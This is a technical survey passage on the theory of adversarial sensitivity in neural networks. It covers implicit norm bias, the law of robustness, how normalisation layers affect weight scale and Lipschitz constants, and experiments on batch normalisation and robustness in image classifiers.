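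Frei and colleagues explain the result with a linear classifier whose weight vector is the sum of y_q·μ_q/d over all clusters q, where μ_q is the cluster's centre and y_q its label. Its scores on new examples are of order 1. But because every cluster contributes to the weight vector, its length is of order √(k/d), so a perturbation of order √(d/k) can flip the prediction. Near each example, the robust network responds only to changes in the direction of that example's cluster centre. The nonlinear networks that gradient flow finds are sensitive to all k directions, like the linear classifier.

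Small norms therefore do not reduce ordinary accuracy in this setting. The direction that separates the classes with the smallest weights uses all the clusters at once, which makes the classifier very accurate on new examples but also very easy to attack.

### Changing which network has the smaller norm

The conflict depends on the activation function. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, studied similar data with K clusters whose centres have length 1 and are exactly orthogonal. They replaced the output of each hidden unit with

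[ReLU(w·x)]^p / ‖w‖^(p−1).

For p = 1 this is the usual ReLU. For larger p, the unit responds much less to inputs at a wide angle to its weights. The network is still homogeneous of degree 2, so the same kind of implicit bias applies.

A short calculation shows how p changes the preferred solution. Suppose the positive class has six clusters. One unit pointing in their average direction has a cosine of 1/√6 with each centre, so for an output of 1 the product of its incoming norm and outgoing weight must be 6^(p/2). Six separate units, one per cluster, need a product of 1 each, or 6 in total. Half the smallest sum of squares is therefore:

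| Exponent p | One shared unit | Six separate units |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (ReLU) | 2.4 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 14.7 | 6 |

With p = 3, the separate units have the smaller norm and are also the robust choice. Min and Vidal prove that when the noise is small, a perturbation slightly longer than 1/√K flips the prediction of the classifier with one shared ReLU unit per class. With separate units and p ≥ 2, no perturbation shorter than about √2/2 ≈ 0.71, half the distance between two cluster centres, flips the prediction. For K = 100 clusters, the two radii are 0.1 and 0.71.

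These proofs concern classifiers that Min and Vidal wrote down explicitly. They conjecture that gradient flow finds these classifiers from small initial weights, and they support this with a partial analysis of the early phase of training and with experiments on ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions. In the experiments, the trained networks closely matched the predicted classifiers for p = 1 and p = 3.

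They also trained networks to classify handwritten digits as even or odd. Larger values of p gave higher accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks and slightly higher accuracy on unperturbed digits. But the hidden units did not learn individual digits, so the theory only partly explains this improvement.

### How close real training comes

Ordinary training meets few of these assumptions exactly. It usually stops long before the direction of the weights has converged. Vardi and colleagues trained until the loss was below 10⁻³⁰, which required raising the learning rate by 10% every 100 steps. Jiang and colleagues stopped training at a loss of 0.01.

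Which norm of the weights training minimises depends on the optimiser. *Flavors of Margin* (2024) extends the convergence result to steepest descent in other norms. Coordinate descent, for example, minimises the ℓ1 norm, and sign gradient descent minimises the ℓ∞ norm. The theorems on fragile networks assume the ℓ2 norm, two classes and two layers, although the convergence result also covers deeper homogeneous networks.

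The assumptions about the data are the furthest from practice. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so the first theorem allows at most 1,024 training images even if all of them are orthogonal, but the dataset has 50,000. Vardi and colleagues relax this condition so that it applies only to the examples with the smallest margin, but nobody knows in advance how many there will be. With 3,072 coordinates, exactly orthogonal centres and noise of σ = 1/√d, the cluster theorem allows at most nine clusters. With σ = 1, even two clusters need about 1.4 million coordinates.

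Real images have some cluster structure. Min and Vidal found that after subtracting the average image, two images of the same handwritten digit tend to be strongly correlated, while images of different digits have small or negative correlations. The theorems' conditions are sufficient but, as the experiments with larger datasets suggest, not necessary. They prove that implicit norm minimisation can cause adversarial sensitivity, but not that it is the main cause in large image networks.

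### Networks with random weights

Small adversarial perturbations exist even before training. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ2 Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) considers networks with random Gaussian weights in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. For most such networks and most inputs x in d dimensions, gradient flow on the input flips the sign of the output within a distance of order ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors.

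Even a random linear function has a decision boundary close to most high-dimensional inputs. If w points in a random direction in d dimensions, it is nearly perpendicular to x, so |w·x| is typically about ‖w‖·‖x‖/√d. The distance from x to the boundary is |w·x|/‖w‖, or about ‖x‖/√d. This is 1/28 of the input's length for an image with 784 pixels, and about 1/388 for a 224 by 224 colour image, which has 150,528 coordinates.

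Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues (2021), in *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks*, showed that one gradient step of about this size is enough to find an adversarial example in a random two-layer network. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the scaling to any fixed depth and a wide range of widths. They prove that the gradient hardly changes within a fairly large ball around the input, so the network is almost linear there. This holds whatever the scale of the weights.

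Depth matters because a random network's output is almost constant if the number of layers grows as a suitable power of d. Such a network has no adversarial examples, but it is also useless as a classifier. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, obtain the ‖x‖/√d scaling for convolutional networks of fixed depth with smooth activations, which exclude ReLU.

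Trained networks are not random, so these results do not apply to them directly. Daniely and Schacham also trained networks with two to eight layers to distinguish even from odd digits, using images rescaled to length 28. For most images they found adversarial perturbations only a few units long, compared with ‖x‖/√d = 1.

### The law of robustness

The results on implicit bias concern which network training finds. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked whether a network with a small Lipschitz constant exists at all if it has only p parameters. Their theorem applies to n training examples with d-dimensional inputs of length about 1 and labels between −1 and 1. Let σ² be the average variance of the label once the input is known. With high probability, every function in the class whose mean squared training error is at most σ² − ε has a Lipschitz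 constant of at least

(ε/σ)·√(nd/p),

up to constants and logarithmic factors. A constant of order 1 therefore requires about nd parameters, d times as many as it takes merely to fit n numbers.

The theorem has three main assumptions:

- **Bounded parameters.** The parameters grow at most polynomially with n and d, and a small change in them changes the function only slightly.
- **Isoperimetry.** Any function with Lipschitz constant L is within t of its average, except with probability at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)) for a constant c. Gaussian inputs and uniform inputs on a sphere satisfy this, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions.
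- **Label noise.** The variance σ² is positive.

The proof first bounds the probability that a fixed function with Lipschitz constant L fits random ±1 labels on n examples in d dimensions. By isoperimetry, a function with small L is almost constant on most inputs, so it rarely gets close to both +1 and −1. Its probability of fitting all n examples is at most about exp(−nd/L²). If the class has p parameters, about e^p functions are enough to approximate every function in it, up to logarithms in the exponent. The probability that any of them fits is then at most about exp(p − nd/L²), which is tiny unless L is at least of order √(nd/p).

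Without noise there would be no such limit, because the labels could follow a smooth function that a small network can represent. With noise, even the best possible prediction has an expected squared error of σ². A function that does better than this on the training set has to follow the random deviations of individual labels, which makes it steep. Bubeck and Sellke point out that the limit does not apply if training stops once the error reaches the noise level.

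Suppose a network with 1,649,402 parameters, as many as the small Inception model that fitted random labels, exactly fits random ±1 labels on 50,000 inputs with 3,072 coordinates. Then σ² = ε = 1, and

√(nd/p) = √(50,000 × 3,072 / 1,649,402) ≈ 9.7.

With 50,000 parameters the value would be about 55, and reducing it to 1 would take about 154 million parameters. These figures leave out the constants. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) restates the theorem with an explicit factor of 1/512 and a logarithm in the denominator, which reduces 9.7 to less than 0.02 if c = 1. Two inputs of length 1 with opposite labels are at most 2 apart, so the Lipschitz constant must already be at least 1. The proven bound therefore adds nothing at this size, and the law is useful only for showing how the Lipschitz constant scales.

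The scaling is essentially the best possible. A smooth bump of the right height at each training input fits all the labels with n(d + 1) parameters and a Lipschitz constant of order 1. Projecting the inputs onto fewer dimensions first gives similar constructions with fewer parameters.

Bubeck and Sellke estimated, in a comparison they call "highly speculative", that MNIST has an effective dimension of 15 to 150 and that a robust model would therefore need 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. In earlier experiments, robust accuracy rose sharply at about 2 × 10⁵ parameters and reached about 95% at 3 × 10⁶. But those experiments measured accuracy on new images under ℓ∞ attacks, whereas their theorem concerns training error and the Euclidean Lipschitz constant. It is also unclear how much label noise real images have and whether they satisfy isoperimetry.

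Later work has weakened some of the law's assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) extends it to distributions without isoperimetry, and *Four Extensions* covers dependent training examples and functions with several outputs.

The law also limits norm-based control, because the product of a network's spectral norms is at least its Lipschitz constant. A network with too few parameters therefore cannot fit noisy labels and keep this product small. Adding parameters makes a smooth fit possible but does not ensure that training finds it. In the cluster setting of Frei and colleagues, gradient flow leads to fragile networks at every width.

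## What normalisation layers do to scale and sensitivity

The bounds and theorems so far concern networks in which larger weights produce larger outputs. But most large networks contain normalisation layers, which rescale activations using their mean and spread. These layers cancel the scale of the weights before them, so a norm of the raw weights is a poor guide to both capacity and sensitivity. The network's sensitivity then depends largely on how much its activations vary over the data.

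### Four kinds of normalisation

Let z be the weighted sum computed by a hidden unit. The formulas below include a small constant κ, typically 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁶, to prevent division by zero.

- **Batch normalisation** computes the mean μ and variance σ² of z over the examples in a training batch and outputs γ(z − μ)/√(σ² + κ) + β. Training learns the gain γ and the shift β for each unit. After training, the network uses fixed values of μ and σ², usually running averages from training, so its output for one input no longer depends on the rest of the batch.
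- **Layer normalisation** uses the same formula, but computes μ and σ² for a single input, over the N units of a layer.
- **RMSNorm** leaves out the mean and the shift. Unit i outputs γ_i z_i/√(r² + κ), where r² is the average of the squared z_j over the layer. Language models often use RMSNorm or layer normalisation.
- **Weight normalisation** acts on the weights instead of the activations. It writes a unit's incoming weights as w = g·v/‖v‖₂, and training learns the length g separately from v, which only sets the direction.

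### Scaling the weights leaves the output unchanged

Suppose we multiply a unit's incoming weights by c > 0 just before batch normalisation. Then z, μ and σ all grow by a factor of c, and the normalised value becomes

c(z − μ)/√(c²σ² + κ) = (z − μ)/√(σ² + κ/c²).

Scaling the weights before a normalisation layer by c has the same effect as dividing the stabiliser κ by c². With a standard deviation of σ = 1 and κ = 10⁻⁵, any c above 0.1 changes the result by less than 0.1%. The invariance to scale fails only for very small weights. For example, at c = 0.001 the normalised value falls to about 30% of its original value.

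Batch normalisation allows a different scaling factor c for each unit. In layer normalisation and RMSNorm, the units of a layer share one divisor, so the same c must apply to all of them. In weight normalisation, the length of v has no effect on the output.

Scaling the weights before a batch normalisation layer leaves the function unchanged without the compensating change in the next layer that ReLU rescaling requires. Even the path norm is therefore unreliable when computed from the raw weights. Multiplying the weights before each of 20 batch normalisation layers by 10 multiplies the raw path norm of a plain network by 10²⁰ without changing the function.

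A trained network with batch normalisation has a simple remedy. Since μ and σ² are now fixed, the layer is an affine map, and we can merge it into the weights before it:

w′ = γw/√(σ² + κ).

A similar formula gives the new bias. The result is an ordinary ReLU network, to which the earlier norms and bounds apply. Jiang and colleagues merged the layers in this way before comparing measures of generalisation. The method does not work for layer normalisation or RMSNorm, because their divisor changes with the input.

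### What weight decay does instead

Weight decay cannot limit a network's capacity by shrinking weights whose size has no effect on the output. Van Laarhoven (2017), in *L2 Regularization versus Batch and Weight Normalization*, pointed out that decaying such weights mainly changes the effective learning rate.

If multiplying the weights w by any positive c leaves the loss unchanged, the gradient at cw is 1/c times the gradient at w. Let G be the length of the gradient when w is rescaled to length 1. At length ‖w‖, the gradient has length G/‖w‖, so a step with learning rate η turns w through an angle of about ηG/‖w‖². Only the direction of w affects the loss, so the effective learning rate is η/‖w‖². If w is halved, a step turns it as far as if the learning rate had been quadrupled.

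The gradient is also perpendicular to w, because moving along w does not change the loss. Each gradient step therefore makes w longer and adds η²G²/‖w‖² to its squared length. Weight decay of strength λ removes about 2ηλ‖w‖² per step. If G stays roughly constant, the two effects balance when

‖w‖⁴ = ηG²/(2λ),

and the effective learning rate is then √(2ηλ)/G. Quadrupling the weight decay doubles this rate, but it does not remove any function from the class that the network can compute.

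This complicates experiments with norm penalties. Liang and Huang penalised the convolutional layers of networks with batch normalisation but not the normalisation layers, so the penalty may have acted in large part by changing the effective learning rate. Weight decay still has its usual effect on gains, the last layer and any other weights without a normalisation layer after them.

### What still sets the output scale

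RMSNorm limits the length of its output vector, whatever the weights before it. *A Qualitative Test-Risk Mechanism for Scaling Behavior in Normalized Residual Networks* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this length is at most γ_max√N, where γ_max is the largest absolute gain and N is the number of units. For 1,024 units with gains of 1, the limit is 32. If a last layer with spectral norm 2 follows, the vector of scores has a length of at most 64.

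In a plain ReLU network, only the last normalisation layer and the weights after it set the scale of the scores, and therefore of the raw margins. Multiplying all the gains and shifts of an earlier normalisation layer by a positive constant c multiplies the ReLU outputs by c, but the next normalisation layer cancels the change. In a residual network, the gains inside a block also determine how much the block adds to its input.

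Limiting the norm of a function's output does not limit the function's slope. For example, a function whose values stay between −1 and 1 can still go from −1 to 1 over a tiny change in input.

### Two slopes that the weights do not reveal

Suppose an input feature x has a standard deviation of 0.1 over the training data, and a unit multiplies it by w before batch normalisation with a gain of 1. The standard deviation of wx is 0.1|w|, so the slope of the normalised value with respect to x is

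w/(0.1|w|) = ±10.

Weights of 1 and 100 both give a slope of 10, so moving x by 0.05 changes the normalised value by 0.5 in either case. A smaller weight reduces the slope only when the stabiliser κ is no longer negligible. With κ = 10⁻⁵, the slope is 9.5 for a weight of 0.1 and 3.0 for a weight of 0.01.

With several inputs, the slope is ‖w‖/σ, where σ is the standard deviation of w·x over the data, so it depends only on the direction of w. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 0.1, a unit that reads only the first has a slope of 1, one that weights them equally has a slope of 1.4, and one that reads only the second has a slope of 10. Batch normalisation therefore makes units sensitive if they respond to directions in which the data hardly vary.

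RMSNorm can be steep because its divisor shrinks with the input. With gains of 1 and κ = 10⁻⁶, the divisor for an input close to zero is about √κ = 0.001, so the slope at zero is 1,000. At an input with root mean square r, the slope is at most 1/√(r² + κ), which is about 1 for r = 1. The slope reaches this maximum for changes perpendicular to the activation vector. Changes along the vector have almost no effect because they mostly alter its length, which the normalisation largely removes.

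These steep slopes can multiply across layers. In a chain of ten such layers with identity weight matrices, the slope at zero is 10³⁰. An input with a root mean square of 10⁻³⁰ grows to about 10⁻³ after the ninth layer and about 0.7 after the tenth. Ordinary inputs never come this close to zero, but the global Lipschitz constant covers all inputs.

One way to bound a normalisation layer's Lipschitz constant is to assume that the activations stay away from zero. Cheng and colleagues assume that the vector entering each layer has a length of at least r_min, which gives a Lipschitz constant of at most 2γ_max√N/r_min. Alternatively, they use the stabiliser to bound the constant. In *ModHiFi*, Kashyap, Murti and colleagues (2025) use a similar lower limit on activation norms and argue that well-trained transformers are Lipschitz continuous, although transformers in general are not. Their limit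 applies to inputs drawn from the data distribution, but an attacker can look for inputs outside it.

### Does normalisation make networks smoother?

The examples show that dividing by a standard deviation makes a unit steeper when the standard deviation is small and flatter when it is large. Than (2025), in *The Hidden Power of Normalization Layers in Neural Networks*, uses the flattening effect to explain why normalisation helps generalisation.

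The proof extends the product bound by giving each normalisation layer a factor of its own. For K layers,

Lipschitz constant ≤ Π‖W_k‖ · Π‖N_k‖,

where ‖N_k‖ is the Lipschitz constant of normalisation layer k. For batch normalisation with fixed statistics, this constant is small if the activations vary a lot. If every standard deviation is at least 10, for example, K layers reduce the bound by a factor of at least 10^K.

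Without normalisation, some networks have a Lipschitz constant equal to the product of their layers' spectral norms. Than constructs such networks by making each weight matrix a multiple a_k of the identity, so that the network computes ReLU(x) times the product of the a_k. With ten layers and every a_k = 10, the Lipschitz constant is 10¹⁰.

Than trained a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs with the Adam optimiser and a weight decay of 10⁻⁴. The variances in the network's 20 batch normalisation layers were small at the start but grew during training, in some layers even after the training error was close to zero. The product of the inverse standard deviations over these layers was about 10⁻²⁵, and the product of the weight norms was of order 10⁵⁰.

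Multiplying the two figures gives about 10²⁵, so the bound is still useless for both generalisation and robustness. The reduction factor of 10⁻²⁵ also means little by itself, because the standard deviations grow with the weight norms. If we multiply the weights before each of the 20 normalisation layers by 10, the reduction factor becomes 10⁻⁴⁵ and the product of the weight norms becomes 10⁷⁰, but the network computes the same function and the combined bound is still about 10²⁵.

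The 10⁵⁰ figure also comes from a network trained with batch normalisation, whose weights could grow because their size did not affect the output. Training without normalisation would have produced different weights, so the figures do not compare a network trained with it to one trained without it.

Than's formula for the Lipschitz constant of batch normalisation also needs a correction. With fixed statistics, the layer multiplies each feature k by 1/√(σ_k² + κ), so its matrix is diagonal and its Lipschitz constant is the largest absolute entry. Than instead uses the Euclidean length of the vector of diagonal entries. For 512 features, each with a standard deviation of 2, the true constant is 0.5, while Than's formula gives 11.3.

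The correction makes the upper bound smaller. But it also means the least variable feature in each layer determines the constant, whereas the ResNet18 calculation uses one variance per layer. A single feature with a standard deviation of 0.1 is enough to raise the constant to 10.

For layer normalisation, Than's constant is the largest value of 1/√(σ² + κ) over all possible inputs. An input that gives every unit in the layer the same value has zero variance, so the constant is 1/√κ, or 316 for κ = 10⁻⁵. Layer normalisation therefore reduces the bound only when the inputs are restricted to those with large variance.

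Than omits learned gains and acknowledges this as a limitation. With fixed statistics, a batch normalisation layer with gain γ = √(σ² + κ) and shift β = μ returns its input unchanged. Adding batch normalisation layers therefore does not by itself shrink the class of functions a network can compute, so any reduction in capacity has to come from the gains learned in training.

### From local slopes to generalisation

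Than also proves a generalisation bound that uses local Lipschitz constants. It divides the input space into N cells, of which T contain training examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the average loss on new data exceeds the training loss by at most

Σ (m_i/m)·λ_i L_i + C(√2 + 1)·√(T log(2N/δ)/m) + 2CT log(2N/δ)/m.

Here m_i is the number of training examples in cell i, λ_i is the average distance between these examples and new inputs in the same cell, L_i is the Lipschitz constant of the loss within the cell, and C is the largest possible loss. Unlike bounds that use a global Lipschitz constant, this bound allows the loss to be very steep in regions with no data.

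With 50,000 examples, 500 occupied cells and δ = 0.05, the last two terms add up to 0.96C. Using 50 cells reduces them to 0.23C, but each cell then covers about 1,000 images that may differ greatly, so λ_i is large. The bound is then informative only if the loss is very flat across each cell. Than obtains the values for normalised networks by substituting the product bound for L_i, and a product of 10²⁵ is far too large for the bound to be informative.

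### Exponential growth with orthogonal weights

Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026) prove in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization* that batch normalisation can make a network's Lipschitz constant grow exponentially with depth, even if all activations are linear and all weight matrices are orthogonal. Without normalisation, such a network only rotates or reflects its input, so its Lipschitz constant is exactly 1.

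In their setting, the input is a whole batch, written as a matrix X with one row per example and one column per feature. Each layer multiplies X by an orthogonal matrix and then divides every column by its length. The main version does not subtract the mean.

A batch with two examples and two features shows what can go wrong:

- In batch X, the features are (1, 0.001) and (1, −0.001).
- In batch Y, both features are (1, 0).

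The distance between the batches is 0.0014. A rotation by 45 degrees replaces the two features with their sum and their difference, each divided by √2. For X this gives (1.414, 0) and (0, 0.0014), which normalisation turns into (1, 0) and (0, 1). For Y the difference is zero and normalisation leaves it at zero, so the result is (1, 0) and (0, 0). The distance between the two outputs is 1, about 700 times the distance between the inputs.

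Y is rank-deficient because its columns are multiples of one another. X has full rank but is nearly rank-deficient, and normalisation enlarges its small component in the direction that Y lacks.

The general proof considers k examples with k features and measures how evenly a batch spreads over all directions. Its measure, the isotropy, is

I(X) = det(XᵀX)^(1/k) / (trace(XᵀX)/k).

It equals 1 if the columns are perpendicular and equally long, and 0 if the batch is rank-deficient. The argument has four steps:

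1. An earlier result shows that a random rotation followed by normalisation raises the isotropy on average. As long as the isotropy is below a chosen level, some rotation therefore multiplies it by at least a fixed factor r > 1.
2. The proof starts from a batch X with nearly parallel columns and picks such a rotation for every layer. After m layers the batch is well spread out, even if its smallest singular value was exponentially small in m at the start.
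3. Setting the smallest singular values of X to zero, one of them being enough, gives a rank-deficient batch Y that is exponentially close to X. No layer can increase the rank, so Y remains rank-deficient.
4. A well-spread batch is at least its smallest singular value away from every rank-deficient one. The outputs are therefore a constant distance apart, although the inputs were exponentially close.

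The ratio of the two distances grows at least as fast as r^(mk/(2(k−1))), up to a constant. With two features, each layer has four weights, so the growth is also exponential in the number of weights.

Without a stabiliser, however, a single layer can make the ratio arbitrarily large, as happens in the two-feature example when 0.001 is replaced with ever smaller numbers. A stabiliser limits each layer to a factor of 1/√κ, so exceeding that factor takes more than one layer. If κ = 10⁻⁶, the small entries are 10⁻⁹, and two further layers with identity weights follow the rotation, the distance between the batches grows from 1.4 × 10⁻⁹ to 0.8 over the three layers.

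Soleymani and colleagues extend the theorem to normalisation with mean subtraction by using batches whose columns already have mean zero. For ReLU networks, they add a shift of 2 after each normalisation, which makes every value positive, so ReLU changes nothing. The next layer's mean subtraction then removes the shift. They then add a linear classifier whose boundary lies halfway between the two outputs, so an exponentially small change to the batch flips its decision.

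The same construction works for changes to the weights. If the input is the identity matrix, X and Y can each serve as the first layer's weights, so two exponentially close sets of weights give clearly different outputs. Than's claim that normalisation makes the loss smoother at an exponential rate therefore cannot hold for all weights, and again requires large variances.

### Why the two results are compatible

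| | Than | Soleymani and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Type of result | upper bound for every network in a class | lower bound for chosen weights and inputs |
| Batch statistics | fixed | computed from the input |
| Weights | any spectral norms | orthogonal |
| Activations before normalisation | large variance | some combination of features almost zero throughout the batch |

Than's bound becomes large when a standard deviation is small, which is the case the other proof relies on. Normalisation can lower or raise the Lipschitz constant, depending on the weights and the data. Suppose ten linear layers each multiply their input by 10, and the data have a standard deviation of 1. Batch normalisation with fixed statistics reduces the overall slope from 10¹⁰ to 1. If each layer instead multiplies by 0.1, normalisation raises the slope from 10⁻¹⁰ to 1, apart from the effect of the stabiliser.

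The exponential growth does not carry over directly to a deployed classifier. After training, batch normalisation uses fixed statistics, so changing an input no longer changes the divisor. With linear activations, the growth is impossible if the statistics are exact, all gains are 1, and the data have a standard deviation of at least s > 0 in every direction. Each normalised unit then computes an affine function a·x + b with a standard deviation of at most 1 over the data. The standard deviation of a·x is at least s‖a‖, so the unit's slope ‖a‖ is at most 1/s at any depth.

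This limit can still be large because images may vary very little in some directions. The argument also does not cover ReLU networks. Layer normalisation and RMSNorm still compute their statistics from the input after training, which is why the chain of RMSNorm layers above has an exponentially large slope at zero.

Soleymani and colleagues also tested how common the instability is in their setting, using networks with two features. The distance between the constructed batches grew exponentially with depth, and it still did when they applied the same random rotation to both batches. For random pairs of nearby batches, the median and 95th percentile of the growth stayed almost flat, so exponential growth is not typical of random perturbations. An attacker can choose perturbations deliberately, but can exploit the effect only at inputs close to rank deficiency.

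### Noise that adds new directions

Soleymani and colleagues designed an experiment based on the theory. Images of digits, clothing and everyday objects are approximately low-rank when treated as matrices of pixels, because a few singular components contain most of the image. If normalisation amplifies new directions, noise that adds such directions should do more harm than noise of the same size that only changes the strength of existing ones.

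They tested a pretrained ResNet56 on CIFAR-10 and small convolutional networks on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, all with batch normalisation. There were four types of noise, with the same total energy before clipping to the valid pixel range:

- independent noise in every pixel;
- noise in the singular values only, which leaves the row and column spaces of the image unchanged;
- one random pattern added to every row;
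- one random pattern added to every column.

Singular-value noise was the least harmful. Accuracy, confidence and margins fell more slowly than with the other types of noise, and fewer predictions changed. In one example, singular-value noise made a handwritten 5 look more like an 8, but the network still classified it correctly. Barely visible pixel noise made the network misclassify the same digit.

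The comparison between pixel noise and singular-value noise agrees with the prediction, but the row and column patterns fit it less well. These patterns hardly changed the effective rank of the images, and sometimes reduced it, yet they also did much more harm than singular-value noise. The results therefore do not support an increase in overall rank as the explanation, though they may still support a weaker claim about new directions, since each pattern can add one.

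The link to the theorem is also loose, because the theorem concerns the rank of a matrix of examples by features, while the experiment changes the rank of a single image's pixel grid. Another possible explanation is that the edges of an MNIST image are usually black, and singular-value noise leaves black rows and columns black. The other types of noise light up pixels that hardly ever vary in the training data, and a network may react strongly to those pixels for that reason alone.

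On MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, networks with batch normalisation often remained accurate at low noise levels but then lost accuracy abruptly, while matching networks without it declined more gradually. This pattern was clearest on MNIST with pixel, row and column noise. These tests all used random noise, which is weaker than the attacks in the experiments on batch normalisation and robustness.

### Capacity of weight-normalised networks

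Capacity bounds are easier to obtain for weight normalisation because it fixes the norm of each unit's weights. The incoming weights w = g·v/‖v‖₂ have Euclidean length |g|, so limiting |g| limits the per-unit ℓ2 norm.

Neyshabur and colleagues showed with an averaging construction that limiting the norm of each unit's weights does not control capacity in wide networks. If all gains are 1, a hidden layer of h units has a Frobenius norm of √h, and each such layer multiplies the Frobenius bound of Golowich and colleagues by √h.

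Dividing every hidden unit's weights by a further √h gives each hidden layer a Frobenius norm of 1, so the norm product in that bound equals the norm of the last layer. If this norm is at most 10, the bound for 50,000 inputs of length at most 1 is about 0.21 at depth 10, whatever the width. *Optimization and generalization guarantees for weight normalization* (2025) also studies networks whose normalised weight matrices have a Frobenius norm of 1. According to Than, its bound depends polynomially on depth and is of order ρ²/√m, where ρ limits how far the last layer's weights can range.

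The smaller norms may also shrink the margins. A random matrix with h columns and a Frobenius norm of 1 shortens a typical vector by a factor of about √h. Nine such layers of width 100 shorten it by a factor of about 10⁹, so the width factor reappears when we divide by the margin. A trained network can avoid this loss only if its weight matrices have nearly low rank and each layer's output lies along the directions that the next layer preserves.

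Normalising by the ℓ1 norm instead avoids the width factor without the extra division. If the incoming weights have an ℓ1 norm of at most 1 for each hidden unit and at most 10 for the output unit, the path norm is at most 10. For 50,000 images of 3,072 coordinates, the ℓ1 bound of Golowich and colleagues is then about 0.39 at depth 10. Since the path norm also limits the Lipschitz constant for ℓ∞ perturbations, ℓ1 weight normalisation could be used to train robust networks.

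No comparable bound follows for networks that normalise activations within each input. Cheng and colleagues prove one for residual networks that apply RMSNorm or layer normalisation after each block. If P is the total dimension of the weights and B the largest possible loss, its main term is

B·√(2P·log(…)/m).

The norms, gains and Lipschitz constants appear only inside the logarithm, so the bound depends mainly on the number of parameters. With P = 12 million weights and m = 1.27 million training images, √(2P/m) is 4.3, so the bound exceeds the maximum possible loss unless the logarithm is very small.

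## Experiments on batch normalisation and robustness

A trained batch normalisation layer can be merged into the weights, so it can make a network easier to attack only by changing which function training finds. Researchers test this by training the same architecture with and without the layers and attacking both versions.

### The same network with and without the layers

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, mainly compared VGG networks with and without batch normalisation, because this architecture predates the technique and works without it. They trained the networks on ordinary images and then attacked them with 20 steps of projected gradient descent. For SVHN, both versions had eight layers and an initial learning rate of 0.01, and each result is an average of five runs.

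| Accuracy in percent, without / with batch normalisation | No attack | Random noise | ℓ∞ attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG8, SVHN | 92.6 / 94.5 | 83.6 / 78.1 | 27.1 / 10 |
| VGG8, CIFAR-10 | 87.9 / 88.7 | 79 / 73 | 52.9 / 35.7 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.6 / 95.9 | 69 / 58 | 20.3 / 14.9 |
| VGG16, ImageNet (top 5) | 90.4 / 91.5 | 60.7 / 65.4 | 32.8 / 22.0 |

Batch normalisation improved ordinary accuracy in every row of the table but lowered accuracy under attack. The attacks were small. For SVHN and CIFAR-10, the limit of 0.03 applied to rescaled pixels and equals about 3.8/255 and 1.9/255 respectively on the usual scale.

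The WideResNet comparison understates the difference between having batch normalisation layers and having none, because the version meant to have none still had one before the classifier. That version also relied on Fixup, a special choice of initial weights, to train without the other layers.

For ImageNet, Galloway and colleagues tested published networks, counting an answer as correct if the true class was among the five highest scores. Across four VGG depths, batch normalisation lowered this accuracy under attack by 8.5 to 11 percentage points, but improved it under random noise in three of the four cases. The publishers of these networks gave no training details, so the networks with and without batch normalisation may differ in other ways. Architecture also matters, since DenseNet121, which has batch normalisation, reached 34.8% under attack, more than VGG16 without it.

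The Euclidean attacks in the same study are less reliable. Their stated radius was large enough to include every perturbation available to the ℓ∞ attack, so accuracy under them should have been no higher. Yet VGG8 without batch normalisation scored 65.6% on CIFAR-10 under the Euclidean attack and 52.9% under the ℓ∞ attack. The Euclidean attack must have missed many successful perturbations, unless its actual radius was smaller than stated.

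### Image size and weight decay

Galloway and colleagues also claimed that replacing batch normalisation with weight decay removes the link between sensitivity and input dimension. They first trained a linear classifier on MNIST digits and attacked it with ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.1. Without weight decay, accuracy under attack fell from 53.9% at the original image width of 28 pixels to about 18% at width 56 and 5% at width 84. With weight decay, it stayed between about 52% and 54% at widths 56, 84 and 112.

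Doubling an image's width and height replaces each pixel with four copies. A classifier that gives each copy a quarter of the original weight computes the same score and has the same ℓ1 norm, so it is equally sensitive to an ℓ∞ attack. Its squared ℓ2 norm is only a quarter as large, so weight decay has to be four times as strong to have the same effect. The weight decay strengths that Galloway and colleagues chose (0.01, 0.0225 and 0.05) grow roughly in proportion to the number of pixels.

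They explain the benefit of weight decay by the scale of the margins. A linear classifier's margin is ‖w‖₂ times the distance to the boundary. If ‖w‖₂ is large, correctly classified examples contribute almost nothing to the logistic loss. If it is small, the loss is nearly linear in the distance, so training also keeps moving the boundary away from these examples.

The next experiment used a ReLU network with two hidden layers and optional batch normalisation in one of them. The table gives its accuracy under attack.

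| Image width | Weight decay | Without batch normalisation | With batch normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | none | 66.7% | 22.9% |
| 56 | none | 53.2% | 8.6% |
| 84 | none | 47.6% | 6.1% |
| 56 | 0.01 | 87.9% | 66.2% |
| 84 | 0.0225 | 87.9% | 65.1% |

Accuracy still depended on image size after batch normalisation was removed, falling from 66.7% to 47.6% without weight decay. Weight decay nearly removed this dependence both with and without batch normalisation, although ordinary accuracy with batch normalisation then fell from 96.2% to 93.3% as the images grew. The results support the claim about weight decay and suggest that batch normalisation separately lowers robustness at every image size. However, enlarged digits contain no new detail, so the experiment provides little evidence about images that are more detailed.

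### Three explanations

Galloway and colleagues attribute the harm to lost information about distances. Batch normalisation gives every unit the same mean and variance over a batch, so replacing one example changes the representation of all the others. In a deep linear network with random weights, batch normalisation mixed points from two concentric circles by the fourteenth layer, whereas the points stayed separate without it. If this explanation is right, the harm should depend on the batch. In fully connected MNIST networks of up to about 25 layers, robustness did fall as the batch size grew, and networks without normalisation showed no such trend.

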